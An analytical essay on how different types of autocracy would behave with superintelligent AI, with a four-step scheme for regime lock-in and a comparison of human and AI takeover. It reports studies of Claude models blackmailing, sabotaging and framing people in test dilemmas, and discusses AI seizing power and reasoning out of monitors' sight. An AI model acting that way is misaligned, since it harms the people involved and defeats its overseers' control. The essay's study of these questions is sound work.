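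China's classification could also change before any state dominates AI. Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no obvious successor. The next leader could be weaker and answer to his colleagues, or he could inherit a system in which officials have lost the habit of refusing orders.

### Ranking the types

The table ranks the types by their chance of achieving AI dominance. The first two share a rank because the evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

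| Rank | Type | Likeliest case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Developmental party regime with a dominant leader | China | Too few advanced chips |
| 1= | New personalist regime | United States after a seizure of power | Democratic institutions and people who refuse to cooperate |
| 3 | Rentier monarchy | UAE or Saudi Arabia | American control of the chips |
| 4 | Established personalist regime with kleptocratic features | Russia | Sanctions, lack of capital and loss of talent |
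| 5= | Theocracy | Iran | Isolation, war and a weak economy |
| 5= | Totalitarian dynasty | North Korea | Almost no chips or electricity |

Someone who trusts American institutions should put China first, while someone who expects the American lead in compute to grow should worry more about who controls that lead. The first two candidates are far more likely to dominate AI than the Gulf monarchies, and the order of the last three matters little because each has a very small chance.

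No revolutionary ideological regime is near the AI frontier, and a new one would find it hard to get there. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and killed many of the educated people an AI program would need. A fanatic's best chance is to take over a country that already has AI labs and chips. Hitler similarly took over a country with some of the world's best scientists when he became chancellor in 1933. He then drove many of them out, and several helped the United States build the atomic bomb before Germany could.

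## Would a regime's type still matter once it controlled superintelligent AI?

China's leaders need a growing economy, and a usurper in the United States would need at least some soldiers and officials to obey him. *Superintelligent* AI, which would far surpass people at almost every mental task, could end both needs if it also controlled capable machines. Most of what scholars know about autocracies concerns rulers who depend on other people, and a ruler who no longer depended on them might behave quite differently.

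### Which causes of good and bad conduct would remain?

Insiders can remove a ruler only if armed men side with them. When Khrushchev's colleagues dismissed him in October 1964, the head of the KGB was part of the plot, so Khrushchev had nobody to send against them. If AI systems had guarded the Kremlin and obeyed only him, his colleagues could not have removed him by voting. Weeks found that leaders who answer to civilian insiders start fewer disputes, but that finding would not apply to a leader with such guards, because he would not have to answer to insiders.

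However, engineers could build an AI that didn't obey one man, and used force only if, say, five of the seven members of a ruling committee approved. Senior officials would have strong reason to demand this before they handed the army over to AI, because afterwards they would have nothing to bargain with. Such a system could restrain the leader more reliably than human guards do, since nobody could bribe or frighten it. Whether officials got it would depend on how strong they were at the handover, and Xi's colleagues currently look weak.

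The need for labour and taxes would disappear more completely, and a selfish ruler would then lose his main reason to keep people healthy and educated. While robots were still scarce, workers could win concessions by striking, as they did in Gdańsk in August 1980, when they forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. A ruler might therefore treat people well while he built their replacements, and observers could mistake this for benevolence.

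Revolts usually succeed because soldiers or their commanders hold back. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the thousands of police and troops waiting nearby did not attack them. AI soldiers would attack if the ruler ordered it, unless someone had trained them to refuse such orders. Fear of revolt leads rulers to subsidise bread, but also to torture dissidents. A ruler whose AI soldiers removed that fear would lose this reason to do either, so his subjects could end up better or worse off.

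Bad information is the only cause whose removal would clearly help. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding animals to reach the target, production collapsed the next year, and he killed himself. AI officials could have counted the cattle correctly and would have had no careers to protect. Revolutionary regimes would gain the most, because false reports contributed to their worst famines.

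However, accurate information is useless to a ruler who rejects it. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. Accurate information can also make deliberate killing more efficient. A ruler who wanted to deport a minority would also find the families who had hidden their ancestry.

Terrible regimes have often improved after a change of ruler, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. AI might extend the ruler's life or carry out his instructions after his death. This would avoid succession struggles and the risk of a worse heir, but it would also remove the best chance of getting a better ruler. Personalist rulers would have the strongest reason to use AI this way. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

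That leaves the ruler's aims, which AI soldiers, workers and officials would make easier to achieve. The table shows what this would mean for each type of regime.

| Type of regime | What AI dominance would weaken or remove | What would still guide the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental autocracy | Need for growth, and colleagues' power to dismiss him | Aims that the pursuit of growth may have hidden |
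| Kleptocracy | Fear of coups, and the need to buy supporters | His character and appetites |
| Theocracy | Foreign and economic pressure to relax the rules | His reading of sacred law |
| Revolutionary ideological regime | False reports, and dependence on a human army | His doctrine and its list of enemies |

The autocracies with the best records would lose the most restraint if they controlled superintelligent AI. A fanatical regime's record is therefore a better guide to its future conduct than a developmental regime's, because much of the fanatical regime's killing served its aims rather than its needs. An observer can be fairly sure that a fanatical regime would be dangerous but much less sure that a developmental one would be safe, though this doesn't make the two equally dangerous.

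### How autocracies have ended

The median regime in the Geddes data lasted 14 years, and the median military or personalist regime lasted eight. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Democracy followed less than a fifth of the time when force brought a regime down, but almost three-quarters of the time when the regime lost an election or its own leaders changed the rules.

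Revolutionary regimes have been much harder to bring down than other authoritarian regimes. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. The revolutionary ones lasted almost 40 years on average and the others 15, as reported in The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020).

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, attribute this durability to the conflict that follows the revolution. The new government attacks powerful interests at home and abroad, and they fight back. Some regimes are defeated early, like the Khmer Rouge. Those that survive come out with united leaders, an army that the revolutionaries built themselves, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. Revolutionaries who compromise early, as Bolivia's did, avoid this conflict but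 end up with weaker regimes.

Revolutionary regimes usually have strong ruling parties, but these don't seem to fully explain why the regimes last so long. Levitsky and Way found that revolutionary regimes were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year as other party-based regimes. It is harder to show that their early wars made them last longer, because there have been only 20 cases since 1900 and a movement able to win such a war may already have been unusually united.

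Of the revolutionary regimes in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, 71 percent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. If the risk of a regime ending stayed constant over those 30 years, it was about 1.1 percent a year for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the others. Even the lower figure is far too high for lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual risk of about 0.07 percent, one-sixteenth of the risk for revolutionary regimes.

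The next table groups the 20 regimes by how they ended.

| Outcome | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Military defeat | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1979), Afghanistan (2001) |
| Coup or army rebellion | Bolivia (1964), Guinea-Bissau (1999) |
| Elections or reform from within | Nicaragua (1990), Yugoslavia (1990), Albania (1991), Soviet Union (1991), Mexico (2000) |
| Still in power in 2022 | Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda, Vietnam |

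AI dominance would rule out military defeat, and an army of obedient machines would not rebel, so six of the 11 endings could not happen again. The other five regimes faced pressures that AI dominance would also reduce. Nicaragua's Sandinistas, for example, lost an election they held after years of war against American-backed rebels had ruined the economy.

AI could also give any autocracy the advantages that revolutionaries had to fight wars to gain. A kleptocrat could have soldiers as loyal as veterans of the Long March, and could use surveillance to destroy his opponents' organisations before they grew. The large historical differences in how long regimes last would then mostly disappear. Regimes such as personalist kleptocracies, which now look less dangerous because they tend to be short-lived, would therefore look more dangerous.

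### North Korea

North Korea is the closest thing to lock-in so far. It isn't on Levitsky and Way's list, and the Soviet occupation put its first leader, Kim Il Sung, in power. The regime has outlasted the Soviet Union's 74 years and passed from father to son twice. In the 1990s it survived the loss of Soviet aid and a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Kim Jong Un had his powerful uncle executed in 2013, and in 2017 operatives used a nerve agent to kill his exiled half-brother in a Malaysian airport.

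Yet North Korea's government has had to give way to its people at times. During the famine, many North Koreans survived by trading in illegal markets, which officials came to tolerate. In November 2009 the government replaced the currency and wiped out most traders' savings. Prices soared and people protested, which is extremely rare there. The government soon eased its restrictions on the markets and reportedly executed the official it blamed. A regime with AI workers and police would have needed the markets less and had less reason to fear public anger.

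North Korea's regime also depends on China for most of its trade. Its nuclear weapons deter an invasion but don't provide food or fuel. AI could reduce this dependence even if North Korea never came close to AI dominance. 80,000 Hours points out that a totalitarian government could entrench itself in one country using technology it bought, copied or stole. This would be a much smaller disaster than worldwide lock-in, but many more regimes could cause it.

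### Was Kirkpatrick right about revolutionary regimes?

In 1979, the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that traditional autocracies sometimes become democracies but that no communist regime ever had. She was criticising President Carter for abandoning the Shah of Iran and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, dictators friendly to the United States whose revolutionary successors she expected to be worse. Her argument matters for AI because it suggests that some types of autocracy can correct themselves and others cannot.

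Her claim failed as a universal rule within 12 years. Sixteen communist countries existed in 1988. According to Geddes and colleagues, five broke up or merged with a neighbour, five became democracies, and Afghanistan fell to warlords. The regimes in the other five (China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam) stayed in power. The countries that broke up produced 22 new states, of which 12 became democracies at once and nine became autocracies.

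But most of the communist governments of eastern Europe owed their power to the Soviet army, and they fell soon after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that it would not save them. Regimes born of home-grown revolutions are a better test of Kirkpatrick's claim that communist regimes never open up. Levitsky and Way's list of such regimes includes six of the communist governments of 1988, and three of them, China, Cuba and Vietnam, survived. This suggests that communist regimes can open up, though Kirkpatrick was right that they are unusually resistant to it.

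Her optimism about traditional autocracies was only partly justified. Military regimes have usually given way to democracy, as in Argentina and South Korea. Monarchies are the most traditional autocracies, but of the eight countries where one fell after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy as a result.

The Soviet case shows most clearly what AI might change. Gorbachev wanted to repair the system, but as Anderson writes in a review of Levitsky and Way's book, his reforms unintentionally removed the party's supports. In August 1991 hardliners tried to reverse the reforms by force, but the commandos they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament.

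With superintelligent advisers, Gorbachev might have foreseen where his reforms would lead and never begun them, and the hardliners might have won if they had had AI soldiers. The largest liberalisation of a revolutionary regime thus depended on a leader's mistake and on soldiers' reluctance to shoot, both of which would be unlikely under AI dominance. The remaining possibility is that a ruler knowingly gives up power because he thinks it right.

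### How AI could make a regime permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any mental work that people can do, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. A regime might do it in four steps:

1. It stores its values as a mind instead of a text. The mind could be an AI trained for the purpose or an emulation of the ruler, meaning a working copy of his brain in software.
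2. It keeps many copies and compares them regularly, so that the majority corrects any copy that has changed.
3. It asks the stored mind to judge each new situation, then restores the mind from the original so that the experience doesn't gradually change it.
4. It puts AI systems that obey these judgements in charge of the army, the police and the making of new AI.

The second step is fairly easy. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error before the next comparison, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about three of every million comparisons, and with five, in about one of every 100 million. Each further pair of copies makes a wrong majority hundreds of times rarer, so a regime could preserve its founding values for longer than the Earth will exist with only a few extra copies.

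The first and third steps address a weakness of constitutions and scriptures, which later rulers can reinterpret. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, an edition of the same work, gives the example of always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. If those people's minds were stored, nobody would have to guess what they would have wanted. However, a copy of a man from 2026 would have to learn a great deal before it could understand a question from the year 3000. Learning might change its values, but if the regime prevented it from learning, its answers might be worthless.

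Copying the AI would also copy any misunderstanding of what the ruler wanted, and the majority would outvote any copy that happened to be right. The method therefore requires ruler-aligned AI from the start. It protects against random faults but not against an intelligent opponent who changes most of the copies at once, so the regime would also need to have no serious rivals.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes other mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers who no longer died of old age could keep power indefinitely. They could choose the values of the digital minds they created, which might come to outnumber humans. A zealot might also alter his own mind to make himself incapable of doubt. If distant star systems prove much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first may keep them.

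Regimes would differ in what they wanted to make permanent. A fanatic has reason to lock in his doctrine so that even he couldn't change it if he later came to doubt it. A kleptocrat mainly wants to keep enjoying his position, so he might try to extend his life but care little about what happens after his death. The Chinese Communist Party has insisted on staying in power while greatly changing its economic doctrine, which suggests that it would give securing its rule priority over locking in its beliefs. Conditions could still improve under a permanent ruler who can change his mind, but there would be almost no hope of that if the regime's values were permanent.

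### Would the ruler's ultimate aims decide everything?

Althaus and his co-authors emphasize terminal preferences partly on the premise that technology reduces accidents and natural harms. Deaths from hunger and infectious disease have already fallen greatly since 1800. In a world with superintelligent AI, most of the remaining harm might be intentional.

Their second premise is that some harmful aims would survive reflection. Many people who work on AI safety hope AI could serve what a person would want if he knew more and thought longer, instead of what he wants now. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a theocratic leader who obtains such an AI in 2040, after a life of ordering torture and executions. To correct him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. It might instead serve him by sparing him this pain and rearranging the world to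 match his beliefs.

This argument is persuasive when applied to sincere fanatics, religious or secular. It is less helpful for a developmental autocracy, whose leaders may not know what they would want once growth no longer mattered. It can also lead people to underrate the danger of an indifferent ruler, who could kill millions of people to take their land.

In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argued that selfish people are less worrying than fanatics or sadists because others can trade with them. For example, if digital minds can suffer, altruists could pay a selfish developer to use a slightly less efficient training method that caused less suffering. This works only if the altruists own something the developer wants and can't take. A ruler with AI dominance could take anything he wanted from them, which would remove one of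 the main reasons to prefer a greedy ruler to a fanatical one.

### Would secure power make rulers better?

In 2026 a writer on AI alignment argued for a much more hopeful view: secure power would improve most rulers, and one person in control of superintelligent AI would probably produce a good future. The argument has four premises:

- Most people wish others more good than harm, including most people who seek power.
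- Rulers have done most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance, because they were competing with rivals.
- A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, rich and well informed, and generosity would cost him almost nothing.
- People change over decades, and they seldom bind themselves never to change their minds.

The writer gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good long-term outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad one, but admits great uncertainty. These estimates are personal judgements, not calculations.

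The second premise fits some types of regime well. Leopold's agents in the Congo wanted rubber, and Mobutu needed money and a divided opposition to stay in power. Russian landowners, the writer's main example, apparently exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced financial ruin. A kleptocrat or an ordinary monarch with unlimited wealth would have little reason to do any of this. The premise may also fit developmental rulers, since much of their repression protects their hold on power.

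The same premise fits revolutionary rulers badly. Mao had no serious rival when he continued the Great Leap Forward, and the revolutionary leaders in Kim's data remained dangerous long after they had consolidated power. Any of these men could still have died in a coup, so an optimist can correctly reply that none of them was truly secure. But by that standard, no historical case could count against the theory, and none can strongly support it either.

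The optimist also relies on the ruler listening to an honest adviser. A ruler could order his AI to agree with him. The optimist expects him to feel a little ashamed of giving that order and to find it hard to forget, but many rulers have felt no such shame. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI risk, as seeing no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth, power or even a digital body. A ruler who regards doubt as a sin might ask for an adviser that strengthened his faith.

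The last premise has a similar gap. Most people don't bind their future selves, but fanatics might, and some would consider it a duty. Improvement could also come too late for many people. If a ruler took a century to become kind, and his subjects didn't live much longer than people do now, nearly everyone alive at the start would die before he changed.

An overall 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome can hide large differences between types of regime. Suppose nine of ten plausible rulers each have a 2 percent chance of producing such an outcome, and the tenth, a fanatic, has a 40 percent chance. The average is about 6 percent, well inside the optimist's range. Learning that the ruler is the fanatic multiplies the estimate by almost seven, and learning that he isn't cuts it by two-thirds. So someone who accepts the optimist's average still has good reason to care which type of regime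 wins.

### Would human politics become trivial?

A third view is that superintelligence would make the differences between political systems negligible. One commentator compares them to minor rearrangements of power among creatures who would all be nearly powerless beside such an AI. Neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the American constitution, addresses an agent with the power of a god. On this view, accidents of culture and individual psychology would matter more than whether the country that built the AI had a politburo or a parliament.

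A regime's type would not matter if its AI were misaligned, because no regime would be in charge. Whether the ruler came to power through a party or an army would also matter little if he no longer needed either. However, an institution could survive if its members had built their own votes into the AI's chain of command.

But the conclusion doesn't follow if the AI is ruler-aligned. A very powerful AI makes the ruler's aims matter more, because it can carry them out in full. Mobutu and Pol Pot both ruled poor countries, and their different aims led to very different lives for their subjects. With superintelligent AI, Mobutu might have built palaces on every continent and ignored everyone else, while Pol Pot could have tried to remake all of humanity.

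## How does separating the types change the comparison with misaligned AI?

A government with a narrow lead over an autocratic rival can race, which makes the rival's AI dominance less likely but misaligned AI more likely. How much extra risk of misaligned AI it should accept depends on how bad the rival's dominance would be. That could differ enormously between a ruler like Mobutu and one like Pol Pot, so using a single expected value for all autocracies can lead to a bad decision.

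### How much extra risk is worth taking?

Suppose the future can turn out in three ways. A good future, in which AI does what people want and no autocrat controls it, is worth 1. Misaligned takeover is worth 0, the same as an empty world. Dominance by an autocracy with ruler-aligned AI is worth *V* on average. If *a* is the chance of autocratic dominance and *m* the chance of misaligned takeover, the expected value is

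(1 − *a* − *m*) × 1 + *a* × *V* + *m* × 0 = 1 − *a*(1 − *V*) − *m*

Racing lowers *a* by some amount Δ*a* and raises *m* by Δ*m*, so it changes the expected value by Δ*a*(1 − *V*) − Δ*m*. It therefore pays only if

Δ*m* ÷ Δ*a* < 1 − *V*

The government should accept less than 1 − *V* percentage points of extra misalignment risk for each point of autocracy risk that racing removes. If *V* is 0.5, cutting the chance of autocratic dominance from 15 to 5 percent justifies up to 5 points of extra misalignment risk. If *V* is 0, the two dangers are equally bad and the limit is 1. If *V* is negative, the autocracy would be worse than an empty world, and the limit is above 1.

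*V* is the average value across the types of autocracy, weighted by each type's chance of being the one that dominates. The values in the table are invented to show the method. A value as low as −5 would require vast suffering, since a regime that killed everyone would leave a world worth 0.

| Type | Assumed value | Limit if it were the only type | Equal weights | Weights by chance of dominance |
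|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% | 90% |
| Kleptocratic | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 8% |
| Theocratic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 25% | 1.5% |
| Revolutionary | −5 | 6 | 25% | 0.5% |
| **Average value (*V*)** | | | −0.98 | 0.55 |
| **Limit (1 − *V*)** | | | 1.98 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, the government should accept almost two points of misalignment risk to remove one point of autocracy risk, but less than half a point if the weights roughly follow the earlier ranking of foreign candidates. Someone who judges autocracy by Stalin and Pol Pot would therefore tolerate over four times as much misalignment risk as these values justify.

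Thinking only of China leads to the opposite mistake, ignoring rare extreme cases. Such cases can outweigh all the ordinary ones, as with the deaths from past atrocities. If revolutionary dominance is worth −5, leaving that type out lowers the limit only from 0.45 to 0.42. But if it were worth −100, because the ruler wanted to torture people on a large scale, the limit with that type included would be 0.93, even though the type has only a 0.5 percent share of the autocracy risk. If its share were 1 percent, with the extra 0.5 points taken from the developmental type, the limit would be 1.43.

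To decide whether to race, a government needs both the limit and an estimate of how much racing would change each risk. If the limit is 0.45 and a rival has only a 5 percent chance of dominance to begin with, even removing that risk entirely would justify no more than about 2.3 percentage points of extra misalignment risk.

### Misaligned AIs differ too

Giving every misaligned takeover a value of 0 repeats the mistake of treating all autocracies alike. An AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with useless machinery would leave a nearly empty world, although many people would rate it below 0 because of the killing. An AI that kept some human values might leave a world with a good deal of happiness. An AI that created huge numbers of suffering digital minds could be worse than any historical tyrant.

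If the average value of a misaligned takeover is *M*, each percentage point of added misalignment risk lowers expected value by 1 − *M* points, and the limit becomes (1 − *V*) ÷ (1 − *M*). The next table applies this formula to the same invented autocracies.

| Average value of misaligned takeover (*M*) | Weights by chance, revolutionary type at −5 | Weights by chance, revolutionary type at −100 | Equal weights, revolutionary type at −5 |
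|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 3.95 |

Opinions about misaligned AI can therefore matter as much as opinions about autocracy. Raising *M* from 0 to 0.5 doubles the limit.

### Would an AI that took over be worse than a person who did?

Tom Davidson argues for a fairly high *M* in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and ordinary life also rewards them when people can get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a system's actions, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than any society can watch a person. He therefore expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

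Davidson compares the kind of human who would take over the world with the kind of AI that would, rather than a randomly chosen human and AI, because most humans and AIs would not take over. This comparison is less favorable to the AI, because a takeover suggests that its training failed and people know much less about the possible values of future AI than about those of humans.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse the result. Human values follow a bell curve on some scale of goodness, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only agents below −2 would seize power, the humans who would do so average −2.4 and the AIs average −3.6, even though AIs are better overall.

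Davidson thinks this model is too harsh on AI because an AI's willingness to seize power depends more on its *corrigibility*, meaning its readiness to accept correction and stay within the limits people set, than on whether its goals are bad. An AI might want people to be happy and still take over because it thought it could make them happier. A takeover would then be strong evidence that its corrigibility training had failed, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

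Selection also affects which humans would rule, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He grants that a ruler who had everything they wanted would have less reason to mistreat people. He also thinks an AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

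The strength of this selection effect depends on how the autocrat came to power. The human Davidson considers takes over the world for himself or a small group, which best fits a usurper in the United States. A king inherits his throne, so having it is little evidence of his character. A Chinese general secretary has spent decades competing inside a party, which probably selects for ruthlessness as well as competence. But he might gain AI dominance because Chinese engineers succeeded, whether or not he had set out to rule the world, so his dominance would be weaker evidence of bad values than a usurper's.

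### Objections from Davidson's readers

Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* debated its argument on the forum LessWrong. One objected that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system trained to identify tumours in medical images might learn to identify the rulers doctors place beside them. Another reader agreed that an AI may not learn the intended goal, but replied that this doesn't show the goal it learns will be alien to humans. The first reader accepted the criticism. He still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but said he knew of no strong evidence for this.

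The same reader argued that AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another participant answered that past conquerors needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred. The first reader replied that even then the survivors might one day build a better world, whereas extinction is final. The chance of recovery is an advantage of human rule, but lock-in would remove much of it.

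The LessWrong readers also disagreed about whether a dictator would care what happened far away. One expected that a dictator would make life bad near him but would seldom care about other galaxies, so most of the universe might do well. Another thought this was obviously wrong because many people have ugly convictions about how everyone should live. The first view fits a kleptocrat who cares about his own palaces, while a revolutionary with a universalist doctrine is closer to what the second reader had in mind. But even a kleptocrat might claim distant galaxies for their energy if he wanted to live as long as possible.

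The greatest danger of human rule seems to be cruelty. One participant listed motives for hurting people, including revenge, envy, religious dogma and sadism, and argued that most AIs would have none of them. This supports treating outcomes with values far below zero as a risk mainly from human rulers, and among them mainly from fanatics and sadists. But a terrible AI is still possible. Another participant warned that partial alignment can make matters worse, perhaps because an AI that cares about people in a distorted way has more reason to interfere with them than one that ignores them.

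### How far do trained values carry over?

Davidson's optimism depends on an AI continuing to behave well in a situation as unusual as ruling the world. Some readers thought it would not. A sufficiently capable AI might behave well in training whatever its goals, since good behaviour earns reward and avoids correction. Davidson told one sceptic that he would expect Claude to remain nice even to someone it had complete power over.

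Experiments on much weaker systems give some evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

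The most efficient method used conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million *tokens* (word fragments) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

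These results suggest that an AI can learn reasons that apply beyond its training examples, but they leave much doubt. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

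By December the outlook from Anthropic was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often carries over poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which weakens Davidson's assumption that developers will be able to monitor an AI's thinking much better than a person's.

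A takeover would be about as far from ordinary training as a situation could be, and it would show that training had failed in at least one important respect. Davidson may be right that an AI can lose its corrigibility and keep its kindness. But Kutasov and colleagues used the same material to teach models to respect oversight and to behave ethically, so the failure of one lesson might suggest that the other had failed too.

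Another Anthropic researcher, evhub (2025), imagined in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a median human would want. He called it a close decision and said he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about aligning future models. He had already said in the LessWrong discussion that Davidson's view would be correct if alignment were easy. But he expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning for results, which he thought would make alignment much harder. Davidson shares part of this worry, since such training might mostly teach an AI to finish tasks efficiently.

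For a decision about racing, the relevant AI is one that ends up misaligned *because* of the race. Another LessWrong participant suggested comparing worlds where people barely failed to solve alignment with worlds where they barely succeeded. Racing adds little risk if alignment is so hard that careful developers would fail too, or so easy that careless developers would succeed. It matters most in between, where a few more months of work would have prevented the failure. An AI that was almost aligned is more likely to have kept some human values, so its *M* is probably higher than that of a typical misaligned AI.

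### Would a Chinese victory be much worse than an American one?

The essay that expected most people in a CCP-led future to live fairly well still concluded that much value would be lost. Its author thinks the best futures will require moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and that open societies are better at finding them. The author blames China's system of government rather than its culture, because Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal.

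Suppose the essay is right that a comfortable but stagnant future is worth very little compared with the best one, perhaps 0.05 on a scale where the best is 1. If China were the only autocracy that might dominate, the United States should then accept up to 0.95 percentage points of misalignment risk for each percentage point of autocracy risk it removes, even though Chinese rule would be pleasant for most people.

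This calculation assumes that an American victory leads to the best possible future. If an American-led future is worth *G*, the limit is (*G* − *V*) ÷ (*G* − *M*). With *V* at 0.05 and *M* at 0, lowering *G* from 1 to 0.1 reduces the limit from 0.95 to 0.5. So anyone who rates a Chinese-led future poorly for missing most of what is possible has to judge an American-led future by the same standard.

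Several readers who replied to the essay questioned America's advantage. One pointed out that Chinese leaders have changed their worldview radically several times in the past century, so current party doctrine may be a poor guide to the distant future. The author answered that superintelligent AI could be used to keep values from changing. Another reader asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy after developing such AI. The author agreed that this was a real danger, but preferred a country that might become autocratic to one that already was. A third reader expected American outcomes to vary more than Chinese ones, which could make the worst outcomes more likely under the United States.

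People also disagree about which country would share the wealth more widely. In the discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant expected China to distribute it more equally, arguing that American growth has mostly enriched the rich. Another replied that Xi has criticised generous welfare for encouraging laziness and preferred to support industry rather than consumers. The same person thought American voters could change their country's direction quickly if AI took their jobs. That would help only if elections still decided who controlled the AI.

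In June 2026 another writer compared the United States and China and became much more ambivalent about which should win. The writer slightly preferred an American victory, but objected to American uses of AI in war and surveillance and doubted that American leaders would share the benefits of AI fairly. The writer also thought China was too far behind to win, and that fear of a Chinese victory was therefore a poor reason for the United States to rush.

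A participant in the earlier discussion added that a decision-maker rarely chooses between American AI and Chinese AI. The realistic choice may be whether a Chinese system follows an American one by 6 to 12 months or by 3 to 6 months. If the longer lead reduced the chance of Chinese dominance from 5 to 3 percent, and Chinese dominance was worth 0.6, it would justify only 0.8 percentage points of extra misalignment risk. The extra months might also improve safety, but only if the leader used them for safety work instead of racing further ahead.

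### Would a frightened regime guard against rogue AI?

The June 2026 essay also argued, in China's favour, that a party obsessed with keeping power has every reason to fear an AI that might take power from it. By this reasoning, someone who is more cynical about the party's motives should trust it more to stop a rogue AI.

Its author cited two signs that China would put other goals before AI progress. The government had turned away Nvidia's H200 chips even after the United States allowed their sale, and it had publicised court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI. But both have simpler explanations, since China wants its own chip industry and wants to avoid unrest over lost jobs. These actions show that China's leaders are willing to slow AI down for the party's sake, which is weaker evidence that they fear misalignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has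 offered more direct evidence, reporting that a Politburo member he met in China took the danger of AI takeover very seriously.

But leaders can't act on a danger that their officials hide from them. At the end of 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, privately warned former classmates about a dangerous new form of pneumonia. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours. The government confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the disease was passing between people, and it locked down Wuhan three days later. Once the leaders recognised the threat, they acted with a speed and severity that few democracies could match, but by then the virus had spread. A delay of three weeks might be too long with a rogue AI.

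Participants in the discussion of Chinese and American AGI also argued that China had a much smaller community working on the dangers of superintelligent AI. One pointed to a 2024 report by Concordia AI that found some Chinese debate about such dangers, including extinction. Another doubted that American companies were more open, since the leading laboratories publish little in either country. A worried American employee can at least go to the press, while a Chinese one would have to persuade a superior who might not want to listen. Publicity has its limits, though. The June essay notes that Americans have repeatedly told pollsters they are sceptical of AI, yet none of the bills that might have made it much safer had passed.

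Fear of losing power should have different effects in different types of autocracy:

- **Developmental party regimes** have capable engineers and a bureaucracy that can carry out orders. They are the likeliest to turn a leader's fear into effective precautions, provided that officials dare to report failures.
- **Personalist regimes** may be the most afraid of disloyal AI, but they are bad at getting honest reports, as Saddam Hussein found with his nuclear scientists.
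- **Revolutionary regimes** would probably do worst. The Khmer Rouge treated reports of failure as sabotage, and engineers who expected such treatment would have a strong reason to declare an unsafe system ready.

An autocracy's skill at alignment matters because the regime could win the race and still lose control of its AI. If the probability of losing control is *q*, and misaligned takeover is worth 0, the regime's victory is worth (1 − *q*)*V*, where *V* is its value if the regime keeps control. For a developmental regime with *V* at 0.6, lowering *q* from 60 to 20 percent raises the value of victory from 0.24 to 0.48 and lowers the limit for racing against it from 0.76 to 0.52. If China really would guard carefully against rogue AI, there is less reason to race against it.

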